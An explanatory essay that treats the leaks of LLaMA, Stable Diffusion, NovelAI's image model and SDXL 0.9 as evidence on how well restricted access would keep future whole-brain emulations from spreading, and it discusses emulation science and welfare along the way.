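# Leaks of access-restricted AI model weights and what they predict for shared brain emulations

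## Model weights, restricted access and brain emulations

A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers give the files only to approved researchers, testers or customers, but such files have become public downloads several times. The files for Meta's language model LLaMA were publicly available about a week after Meta announced the model in February 2023.

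Neuroscientists may one day face a similar problem with whole-brain emulations ("emulations" for short), which are computer models of particular brains, detailed enough to reproduce what those brains do. A laboratory that emulated a mouse's brain would probably want to share the emulation with colleagues and keep it from everyone else. Nobody has tried this yet, so the history of leaked AI models is some of the best evidence available on how well restricting access would prevent leaks.

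### Weights and copies

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training a program adjusts each of them slightly, over many examples, to make the predictions more accurate. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to disk. Most of the money spent on a model goes into producing its weights. The code that does the multiplying is short by comparison, and for many models it is public.

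A copy of a weights file contains the same bits as the original, so it is the same model. A checksum can confirm the match. This is a short number computed from the whole file, and it almost certainly changes if even one bit does. An ordinary weights file has no link back to its developer, so anyone with a copy can run it on a machine with no internet connection. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may have no sign that a copy was made.

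Size is the main practical limit on copying a model. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits. In a simple four-bit scheme, a program picks a step size *s* for each small block of weights and replaces each weight *w* with the whole number *q* that brings *s* × *q* closest to *w*. For a block containing 0.31, −0.07, 0.52 and −0.70, with a step of 0.1, the program stores 3, −1, 5 and −7. When someone runs the model, these are multiplied by the step to give 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.7, each within half a step of the original weight.

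The seven-billion-weight model now needs about 3.5 gigabytes, plus a little for the step sizes, and fits on an ordinary laptop. The loss in quality is usually slight at eight bits and modest at four, and it grows quickly below about three. The rounding is permanent, so someone with only the quantised file cannot recover the exact original.

### Hosted access and gated downloads

Restricted access means that only approved people may have or use a model or dataset. Under hosted access, those people use it on the owner's machines and receive no copy. OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 this way in 2020. Approved applicants sent text to OpenAI's servers and got text back, and OpenAI could end a person's use of the model by closing their account.

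In a gated download, the owner gives the files themselves to approved people or institutions, called recipients here. Meta shared LLaMA this way, sending the weights to researchers whose applications it had accepted. Once a recipient has the files, the owner depends on the recipient's computer security and on a licence, which is a promise about what the recipient will do.

A leak happens when access-restricted files become available to people the owner did not approve. With hosted access, this requires someone to break into the owner's systems or an insider to take the files out. With a gated download, each recipient also holds a copy, and a leak of any one copy releases the files.

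### What an emulation consists of

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of emulation from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the field, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation matches the outputs of the original system, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. Most programs that imitate something a brain does are not emulations in this sense. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that there was none.

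Zanichelli and colleagues also define "whole brain", a phrase that researchers use loosely, to mean that the model includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the original. An emulation that meets the definition may still be inaccurate, so researchers check its accuracy by comparing its predictions with measurements from the animal.

To build one, researchers first record activity in the living brain. They then fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Finally they tune a computer model until it behaves like the recordings. The work would leave five kinds of file:

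- the raw brain images, which are by far the largest;
- the connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them;
- the fitted parameters, such as how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how much input makes a neuron fire;
- the saved running state, meaning the condition of every neuron and connection at the moment somebody paused the program;
- the simulation code, which works out what each neuron does next.

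Running the emulation requires the connectome, the parameters and the code. The connectome and parameters together serve the same function as the weights of an AI model. The images are not needed once the tracing is finished, though another team could use them to redo or correct it. The program can start from a standard resting condition without the saved running state. But if the emulation can learn, that file contains whatever it has learned since the scan, and a copy without it reverts to the animal as scanned.

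A published fly model shows how short the list can be. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome is in effect a large table *A*, in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ counts the synapses (connection points) from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. A sign can mark whether the connection excites or inhibits. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned such a table into a working model by treating every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and sends out a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. They gave all the neurons identical settings and set the strength of each connection to *g* × *A*ᵢⱼ, with one constant *g* for the entire brain, found by trial and error. Even so, the model produced simple behaviours.

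A mammal would be harder to reduce in this way. Mineault points out that the table leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. These omissions matter less for flies than for most animals, because flies' wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and determines most of their behavior, while the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. A mouse's connectome without its fitted parameters would therefore probably capture much less of the mouse than a fly's connectome captures of the fly.

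### Where emulation stood in 2025 and 2026

No mammalian brain emulation exists. The table shows the state of emulation for the five organisms that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed in September 2025. The mouse and human neuron counts and the example of a mouse model come from a May 2026 article by the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle.

| Organism | Neurons | Wiring map | Widest recording of single neurons | Models |
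|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten datasets | About half of the neurons | Basic crawling, in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly, adult | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming circuits |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; proofreading under way | About 80 percent of the brain | Mostly single circuits and reflexes |
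| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About a million, in the cortex | Regions, such as a 230,000-neuron column of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Very small patches, in clinical settings | Feasibility runs with simplified neurons |

There is still no faithful emulation of the worm, although it has only 300 neurons and researchers published its connectome in 1986. The most advanced model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm, covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces one zigzag style of crawling. Its builders could check their single-neuron models against electrical recordings for just five representative cells. The connectome also doesn't capture all of the worm's signalling, because some of it bypasses the synapses. When Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and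 measured the response across more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict.

Progress since then has been quickest in the fly. On 3 September, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced the finished male map in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The Janelia research campus in Virginia released the data openly, and by 14 September, Mineault reports, hobbyists had connected it to the video games Beat Saber, Doom and Minecraft and to a robot. Although this was an open release rather than a leak, it shows how soon strangers will find uses for brain data once they can download it. The results were less impressive than the videos suggested. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had been overtrained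 on a single song. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these virtual brains are not conscious.

Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a file shared as a brain emulation really is one. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately absurd hybrid of a worm's connectome and a simulated fly's body, with an artificial neural network trained to translate between the two. The hybrid walked very much like a real fly, although its connectome came from an animal with no legs.

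The Allen Institute article puts full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human one a few decades away. It gives no date for the mouse. These forecasts come from people inside the field (someone at the institute co-wrote the 2025 report). Mapping the mouse brain is far from complete. The largest mapped piece is about 0.2 percent of the brain by volume, and current projects aim for 2 to 3 percent. Any claim about leaked mammalian emulations, including how often they would leak, is therefore a forecast.

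### Why unauthorised copies could matter

An emulation that reproduces the causes of a mouse's behaviour might also reproduce whatever makes a mouse feel pain. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for the treatment of virtual animals. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, it says that people should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it with the care they would owe the animal. Under this principle, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is cruel if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel.

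The principle is a rule for how to act when we don't know whether emulations feel anything. Sandberg told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and have no easy way to prove it, so it is sensible to be cautious. That could mean giving the emulation virtual painkillers or building it without a pain system.

Some philosophers doubt that brain emulations could suffer. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) discusses Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular material, for instance on how neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If so, an emulation that copied only the pattern of connections and firing would feel nothing. This is a serious objection, but it lowers the probability of suffering without bringing it to zero, and the expected number of sufferers grows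 with the number of copies. If there is a one in ten chance that mouse emulations can suffer and a thousand copies are running, the expected number of sufferers is a hundred, although the true number would be close to either a thousand or none.

Only running copies count here, since a file on a disk experiences nothing. But whoever holds the file can start any number of runs from it, and can restore the emulation from a backup and put it through the same procedure again.

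Authorised laboratories might not treat emulations well. Chomanski cites John Basl's observation that research on artificial consciousness has no equivalent of the oversight that protects research subjects. He also notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most. Still, a university or funder knows who its researchers are and can ask what they are doing. Chomanski suggests, among other measures, licensing the people who create emulations, monitoring them, and letting outsiders sue on behalf of a mistreated animal emulation. All of these require knowing whom to license, monitor or sue, which may be impossible after a leak. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, lists "illicit copying" among the violations that an emulation could suffer undetected, and suggests encryption or tamper-resistant hardware as a partial defence.

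Secrecy may not be the best policy, though. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the technology depends partly on computer security. They argued that openness makes emulation safer if the machines that run it can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favoured open research and open-source code. Because they were writing about catastrophe and geopolitics, their argument doesn't refute the case for protecting a possibly sentient mouse emulation from strangers. Preventing catastrophe and protecting emulations both depend partly on how well people guard valuable files, and leaked AI models offer some evidence on that.

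### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among past cases of some kind, which makes it a natural starting estimate for a new case. If 2 of 40 bridges built to one design cracked within ten years, the base rate is 5 percent. An engineer assessing the forty-first bridge would start with that figure and adjust it for anything unusual about the bridge.

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. The choice of cases can determine that rate. For example, a list of AI models drawn from news stories about leaks would give a leak rate of 100 percent, because files that don't leak rarely make the news.

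## How LLaMA passed from approved researchers to the public in a week

LLaMA is a good first case because one of the people who spread the files wrote down what he did as he did it.

### The release

LLaMA came from Meta's scientists in Paris, who called it Genesis and wanted to release it as open source. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta's legal and policy teams pushed back. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg that an open-source release could attract regulators who were already watching the company. Zuckerberg wanted to get a project out fast after ChatGPT's release. Meta settled on a gated download, which looks like a compromise between the two sides.

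Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) lists four versions, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Academic researchers, people affiliated with governments or civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories anywhere in the world could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. Meta wanted people without huge computing resources to be able to study such models, and it gave preventing misuse as a reason for its non-commercial licence. The same announcement describes Meta as "publicly releasing" LLaMA, even though access required an application.

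An applicant filled in that form on Google. Once Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a "signed" link, according to the instructions in *LLaMA*, its public page for the model's code. A signed link is a web address containing an access code that the server checks before it sends a file. The server doesn't check who is using the link, so anyone who has it can use it until it expires or the owner disables it. The applicant pasted the link into a short script from Meta, which inserted each file's name into the link and downloaded the files one by one. A single link therefore gave access to every version of the model, from the smallest to the largest.

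How carefully Meta vetted applicants is unclear. A New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald reported that applicants gave an email address and that Meta vetted them before they could download anything. The Decoder pointed to numerous Reddit comments claiming that Meta gave access without much questioning. Those comments are weak evidence, since applicants whom Meta refused would have had no easy approval to report.

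Recipients also accepted Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which barred them from using, copying or distributing the model for commercial, military or surveillance purposes, among others, and reserved every right that Meta had not expressly granted. The download included nothing that enforced these terms.

### The torrent

In early March, somebody posted the files as a torrent on the message board 4chan. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the poster's pseudonym as "llamanon" and the time as around 9:45 p.m. in India on Thursday, 2 March. The post appeared in a long thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the torrent to Friday, 3 March. The leak therefore came six or seven days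 after the announcement.

A torrent lets people share large files without a central server. The program that creates one divides the files into small pieces and computes a checksum for each. Each downloader fetches pieces from whoever already has them, compares each piece with its checksum, and passes it on to others. Once a few other people have complete copies, the first poster can disconnect. No single machine is essential then, so the owner of the files has no one person to ask to remove them.

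Somebody soon posted the link on Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They did it through a pull request, a proposed change that visitors can read whether or not the project's owner accepts it. The request proposed adding the torrent next to Meta's application form, on the pretext of saving the company bandwidth. A second pull request linked to a torrent of another set of weights. Several torrents were in circulation by the time CyberScoop reported on the leak.

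### A shortcut through Meta's server

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, started downloading the torrent that weekend. He described what happened next in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and published the transcript under his username, shawwn (2023). The transcript is one participant's recollection, and he was plainly proud of his part. Readers can check some of it against notes he posted on the night itself, also as shawwn, in *llama-dl*, the page for a small download script.

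Presser recalled that the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours. He didn't want to wait, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found Meta's download script, with the leaker's own link still filled in. The link downloaded the files directly from Meta's server at up to 220 megabytes a second, and within about half an hour Presser was experimenting with the model. He then wrote a script that let anyone use the link, and announced the script on Twitter.

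Meta closed the link within about two hours of the announcement, but Presser already had the complete set and could put up his own copy. Cost is the usual obstacle, because most storage companies charge for every gigabyte downloaded, and a popular model can run up a bill of thousands of dollars. Presser used Cloudflare's R2 service, which did not charge for downloads. He recalled leaving a party with friends around 2 a.m. to set up the mirror and having it ready 90 minutes after he began. This fits his notes, in which he wrote at 2:43 a.m. US Central time that Meta had shut the link and that he was already copying the files, and at 3:58 that he had finished.

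The four versions totaled 235 gigabytes. The table shows how long it takes to download them by each route, based on Presser's interview, his notes and a later version of *llama-dl*. The speed in the first row is calculated from the time he gave.

| Route | Speed | Time for all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Torrent, as Presser recalled it | At most 4 megabytes a second | More than 16 hours |
| Torrent, in his notes of 4 March | 11 megabytes a second | About 6 hours |
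| The leaker's link to Meta's server | About 200 megabytes a second | 19 minutes |
| Presser's mirror | 40 megabytes a second | 98 minutes |

The two torrent figures could both be right, since a torrent's speed varies with the number of people sharing it. Even at the slower speed, someone could have downloaded everything within a day of the 4chan post. The link and the mirror made the model easier to download and probably brought in people who would not have used a torrent. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model, but he had no count.

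People who had the files still needed hardware that could run LLaMA. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint, because most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. But on 5 March Presser quoted a user of the forum Hacker News who was running that version on one rented chip for $1.50 an hour, after quantising it to eight bits per weight.

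The skill needed to get good output from the model was a second obstacle, which did not last much longer than the first. Many early users found the output poor, and Presser traced the problem to the example code Meta had published with the model. A language model produces a list of likely next words, and separate code picks one of them. Presser thought Meta's code picked too randomly, and it had no setting to discourage repetition, so the model kept repeating itself. He changed the settings, judged the results close to those of OpenAI's GPT-3, and had published the improved code by 7 March, four or five days after the leak.

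### Checking the files

Early reports of the leak were cautious, since anyone could have posted 235 gigabytes of junk data under the LLaMA name. Nellis reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that Reuters could not verify the claims on 4chan. Two people got further in checking them.

Presser checked the 4chan torrent against files he had downloaded through the leaker's link. He pointed a torrent program at those files and gave it the torrent's identifier. A torrent program checks the pieces already on the disk and downloads any that are missing or wrong. Presser's program began sharing the files immediately, and he concluded that every file matched. The torrent therefore contained the same files as the server behind the link. It is safe to infer that the server was Meta's, because the link stopped working so quickly after he publicised it.

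Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, did the other check by comparing the leaked files with the official model Meta distributed. He told The Verge that they matched.

Meta would not discuss whether the files were authentic. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that the company did not deny the leak and appeared to be sending takedown notices against copies of the model. One notice called a copy an "unauthorized distribution" of Meta's property. These responses leave little doubt that the leaked files were real, since Meta was unlikely to claim a fake as its property.

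### Who leaked them

The link in the torrent was also a clue to the leaker's identity. Presser did not think that a Meta employee was responsible. Without access to Meta's records, he guessed that the company generated a separate link for each approved applicant and kept a list, so it could identify the leaker by finding the matching link. He said he would be "shocked" if Meta did not do this. Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had put the identifying code in the link specifically to catch leakers, but it gave no source.

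A match in Meta's list would have shown whose link it was, but it would not have proved who posted the torrent. An approved researcher could have forwarded the email to a colleague or kept the files on a server the whole laboratory used. A thief could have taken them from the researcher's computer, or the applicant could have lied about who they were.

Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. Nobody appears to have publicly named the leaker, and there is no public sign that Meta took action against the leaker. Meta may well know who it was, but if so, other recipients learned nothing from the company about what happens to people who leak.

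The clue was also an accident, because the link was in the download script, which a more careful leaker would have deleted before making the torrent. Weights alone can identify a leaker if the owner makes tiny changes to a few of them, different for each recipient, and then looks for those changes in a leaked copy. Di Ferrante's comparison suggests that Meta did not do this. If his official copy came through someone else's link and matched the leaked one exactly, the two recipients had identical files, and the weights could not have shown which of them was the source.

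### Meta's reply and the senators' questions

In a statement on Monday 6 March, Meta said it had shared LLaMA for research, as it had shared earlier language models. It conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but did not say whether they had succeeded. It said its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness, and Nellis reported that the company had no plans to change it.

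Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary AI model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. If that was right, Meta had shared earlier models through much the same procedure without a leak, so the procedure alone cannot explain what happened to LLaMA. Demand may have made the difference. Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on many standard tests, and it could run on a single data-centre chip. Far more people had reason to want a model like that than one that was weaker or too big to use.

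Three months later, on 6 June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and what technical and administrative safeguards it had used to keep the model from the public. They also asked whether Meta had considered hosted access, either through an interface like OpenAI's or in a closed environment run by Meta. They requested answers by 15 June.

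Meta does not appear to have published any answer to the letter. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on it and reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting. The best available figure for the number of recipients comes from The New York Times, which reported in December 2023, without explaining where the number came from, that Meta had released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company. It is also unclear how many of them had downloaded the files by 3 March, so the number of people able to leak them that week may have been much smaller.

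In July 2023 Meta (2023) announced that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA, but it did not say how many it had granted. Using 100,000 as the number of recipients would make the estimated chance of each one leaking the files 25 times lower than using the figure of 4,000.

### What the approval process controlled

Meta asked applicants who they were and what they wanted the model for, and sent download links only to those it approved. For about a week, this presumably kept out many people who would have misused the model. But a person's employer and research plans are weak evidence of whether they will share files with a friend or whether their laboratory's server is secure. Once an approved applicant had downloaded the model, no technical barrier prevented further copying.

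With thousands of recipients, vetting has to be almost perfect, because one person is enough to leak the files. Even if only one in a thousand of the applicants Meta approved would ever post them, a group of 4,000 recipients would include about four such people on average, and the chance of it including none would be about 2 percent.

After the leak, Meta could still switch off only the link, which led to its own server. The link was still working on 4 March, a day or two after the torrent appeared. Switching it off ended Presser's shortcut but did not affect the torrent or any copies people had already made. For Llama 2, launched in July 2023, Meta sent out links that expired after 24 hours or a certain number of downloads. A limit like that might have spared Meta the embarrassment of serving the leaked model from its own machines, but it would not have stopped a recipient from making a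 torrent.

The hosted access that the senators asked about would have prevented such copying, but it would also have ruled out some of the research LLaMA was meant for. The senators acknowledged that having the full model allows kinds of testing and joint development that are harder with closed systems.

Meanwhile, the approval process still restricted the people who respected it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Biderman told The Verge that if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology within legal and ethical limits, others would find it harder to release anything.

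In the notes he posted that night, Presser wrote that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers, and that although such models might become dangerous within ten years, they were not dangerous yet. He knew that using somebody else's private link might be illegal, but he reckoned that Meta would not risk its reputation by pursuing people for using a model it advertised as "open source". The licence and the threat of legal action could deter only people who expected Meta to enforce them, and Meta's talk of openness gave Presser a reason to think it would not. An owner that had never described its model as open, and had publicly acted against a leaker, might have deterred more people.

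## Image-model leaks: Stable Diffusion, NovelAI and SDXL 0.9

Two image generators leaked in the seven months before LLaMA did, and a third followed in July 2023. Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 probably leaked through people their developers had approved for access. Intruders stole NovelAI's model from the company, which had not shared it with anyone.

### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stable Diffusion produces a picture from a written description. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the description, until a picture is left. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led its development, and the start-up Stability AI trained it on its own computers.

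Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, so it takes little computing power to run. Rombach (2022) explained in *stable diffusion*, his notes on the model, that the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers for each remaining point. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, three for each pixel. The compressed version has 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384, so the model handles 48 times fewer numbers.

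Stability AI promised in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that the model would run on a consumer graphics card with under 10 gigabytes of memory. Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, puts an early public version at about 890 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up roughly 3.6 gigabytes, which would download in about 15 minutes at 4 megabytes a second, the slower of the two torrent speeds in the LLaMA leak. Hardware kept some people from running the largest version of LLaMA, but anyone with a good gaming computer could run Stable Diffusion.

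The developers opened access in stages. More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day, apparently through the chat service Discord. They used a hosted model, so they had no files to leak. Researchers could then request the weights, which they downloaded from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Their licence forbade them to pass on the weights "directly or indirectly" without the authors' consent. The developers called this stage an experiment in safe publication and said they were working on a public release.

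Stability AI's announcement is undated, but other sources agree on when the research stage began. Kirn (2022) reported on 10 August, in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*, that the project had published its code and opened up to academic researchers. Tokenized's *Are you looking for a timeline of all Stable Diffusion release dates?* gives the same day. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), dated 18 August, put the start in the previous week and the number of researchers at just over a thousand. ETCentric wrote that the researchers had received the code, but the code was open to everyone by then, so ETCentric presumably meant the weights. Kirn's headline is a little misleading, since only the code was public.

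The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August, seven days after research access opened. The entry relies on a single TechCrunch article, identifies no leaker and gives no reason for the date, which could be when somebody posted the weights or when somebody first misused them. The possible error is small, though, because the public release came on 22 August, as Willison (2022) confirms in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, and any leak from the research stage before then took less than 12 days.

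The misuse on record from those days is pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images) of celebrities. 4chan users made them, according to the AI Incident Database, which gives no count. The developers had foreseen the risk. Rombach's notes list impersonating people without consent as a misuse, and the researchers' licence prohibited harmful or dehumanising content. But people who downloaded the weights from 4chan had never agreed to that licence. Stable Diffusion also lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures, as ETCentric pointed out. OpenAI could enforce those filters because it ran DALL-E 2 on its own machines.

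For the public release, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) added a checker for explicit images and an invisible watermark to the developers' example program. Both are in the code around the model, and a user could delete them. The leak therefore brought the deepfakes forward by about five days, since people could have made them after the release on 22 August anyway.

Esser's update also replaced the licence with one that let anyone copy and redistribute the model, provided that they passed on a list of forbidden uses. So posting the weights on 4chan broke the rules on 17 August but would have been allowed a week later with the new licence attached.

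Nobody appears to have publicly identified the leaker. A recipient is the most likely source, because about a thousand people had just received the files, but an insider or an intruder could also have taken them from one of the organisations that built the model.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a paid website for writing stories and making pictures with AI, run by Anlatan, a company based in Delaware. According to Wikipedia's *NovelAI*, the site opened in June 2021 as a writing tool and added image generation on 3 October 2022. Anlatan made its image model by further training the openly released Stable Diffusion on a dataset based on Danbooru, a site full of anime-style art. Customers could generate pictures from text descriptions but had no access to the weights.

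On 6 October, three days after the picture service opened, the company announced on Twitter that someone had hacked its GitHub repository and that its source code had leaked. This account is from the Japanese news site Gigazine, as quoted by Wikipedia. ASCII.jp, another Japanese site, dated the leak to 8 October and reported that the hacking method was not public and that the leaked code was probably genuine.

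The company's statement, as Gigazine reported it, mentioned only source code. The intruders also got the model, since Anlatan later complained in a takedown notice that a GitHub user was distributing "our model and development code". Anlatan doesn't appear to have explained how they reached it. Weights are usually too large for an ordinary code repository, so one guess is that the intruders found a password or an address in the code that led them to the company's other storage.

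This was a leak by intrusion, in which someone takes the files from the owner's own systems. In a leak by recipient, someone the owner gave the files to posts them deliberately or fails to guard them. NovelAI had not given the files to anyone, so the case is no evidence about whether vetted people keep their promises.

A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of leak need separate estimates. Let *q* be the chance that an intruder takes the files from the owner in a given year, *r* the chance that any one recipient leaks them in that year, and *n* the number of recipients. If these events are independent of one another, the chance of at least one leak is

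1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Suppose *q* is 2 percent and *r* is 0.1 percent (both figures are invented). An owner who shares with nobody has a 2 percent chance of a leak. With ten recipients the chance is about 3 percent, and with a thousand it is about 64 percent. Vetting can lower *r* and sharing with fewer people lowers *n*, but neither changes *q*. NovelAI had shared with nobody, so *n* was zero and its breach is evidence only about *q*. Any laboratory that gave an emulation to colleagues would run both risks, since it would have to keep its own copy.

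The timing of the breach may hint at what raises *q*. Anlatan had been running its writing service for almost 16 months, and the breach came within three days of when it launched image generation. The new service was immediately popular in Japan, and by 13 October users of the art site Pixiv had posted 2,111 works tagged with its name. The intruders may well have been drawn by this sudden popularity, much as demand may explain why LLaMA leaked when Meta's earlier models had not. But they could have got in before the launch, and one breach is too little evidence to show what raises *q*.

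### SDXL 0.9, summer 2023

Ten months after the first Stable Diffusion leak, Stability AI shared the weights of a successor in much the same way. SDXL 0.9 consisted of a base model of 3.5 billion weights that makes a picture and a "refiner" model that adds fine detail. Stability AI gave the public hosted access through its Clipdrop website and let researchers apply for the files, asking them to log in to Hugging Face with an academic email address. The company planned to collect feedback during a limited research period, then openly release version 1.0 in mid-July.

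Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* was stricter and much more detailed than the few lines that had governed the first model. It made the permission personal to the recipient, who could not "distribute, publish, host, or otherwise make available" the weights without written consent. Any breach ended the licence automatically, but this only removed the person's right to use the files and did not delete them. It also had no effect on people who downloaded a leaked copy, because they had never held a licence.

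SDXL 0.9 leaked around 5 July 2023, about 13 days after researchers could first apply for access. Research access opened on 22 June, according to Stability AI's project notes, copied at Ecosyste.ms' *Generative Models by Stability AI*. The company does not appear to have published a date for the leak, but Aituts' *Stable Diffusion XL LEAK + Midjourney V6 coming NEXT month*, an undated email newsletter, reported that the model had leaked "one day ago". The newsletter also mentions a New York City law on hiring software that took effect "yesterday". The city began enforcing that law on 5 July, which puts the leak on the same day, give or take a day. Civitai started a guide to the model on 7 July, and an early version warned that the files were on torrent sites, which is consistent with that date.

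It is unclear how many people had the files by then. Besides the researchers, Civitai mentioned "a number of testers and community creators" with early access, any of whom could have been the source. Civitai also had a copy, which it had uploaded to its own site but kept closed to downloads until Stability AI gave permission. The model leaked even though at least this one recipient, with a large audience and an obvious interest in publishing, followed the rules.

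People wanted the SDXL 0.9 files even though anyone could already make pictures with the model on Clipdrop. Aituts explained that the online version was for testing and gave users few settings to change. Someone with the weights could change whatever they liked and keep using the model if the website closed. Hosted access therefore satisfies only part of the demand for a model, and the people left unsatisfied tend to be those with the skills to use a leaked copy.

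The leaked model took some effort to use because the download was 91.3 gigabytes and AUTOMATIC1111, the most popular program for running Stable Diffusion, could not run it at first, though another program, ComfyUI, could. Civitai warned of malicious files posing as SDXL and advised readers never to open suspicious files in the older "ckpt" format. Such files can contain hidden instructions that run when a program loads them, while the "safetensors" format, in which Stability AI distributed the model, holds only the model's numbers and their labels.

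Stability AI's staff reacted mildly, at least in public. Joe Penna, a senior member of the team, wrote in a Reddit discussion of the leak, "Am I proud of y'all, or... opposite of proud?" Another commenter called leaking a model instead of releasing it "a beautiful tradition". The company made some effort to remove copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee with the username multimodalart told a user, at Stability AI's request, that the site would make the user's collection of models private until the leaked files were gone. The user deleted the files.

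Civitai noted that by 9 July anyone could download SDXL 0.9 from Hugging Face, though it could find no announcement from Stability AI. On 11 July the application form was back, but Stability AI was accepting every application, so vetting had effectively ended within a week of the leak. Perhaps the company saw no point in screening people for a file that was already on torrent sites, or it may have been preparing for the launch.

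Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, about three weeks after the leak and a little later than planned. Stability AI described both of its parts as improved versions of their 0.9 counterparts. It released them under a permissive licence, while the 0.9 weights stayed under the research licence.

### Leaks shortly before a planned release

The table compares the three cases. The day counts start when someone outside the developer could first get the files and end when the first public copy appeared.

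| Model | Who held the files | Route out | Days from first access to public copy | Release already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | The developers and just over a thousand researchers | Probably a recipient | About 7, and fewer than 12 | Yes, and it came about 5 days after the leak |
| NovelAI | The company only | Intrusion | Not applicable; the company reported the breach 3 days after its picture service opened | No |
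| SDXL 0.9 | The developer, researchers, testers and some community creators; number unknown | Probably a recipient | About 13 | Yes, for version 1.0, which came about 3 weeks after the leak |

In both of the leaks that probably came from recipients, the developer was about to release the model, or a close successor, to the public. A sceptic could argue that these leaks are therefore weak evidence about files that an owner means to keep restricted permanently.

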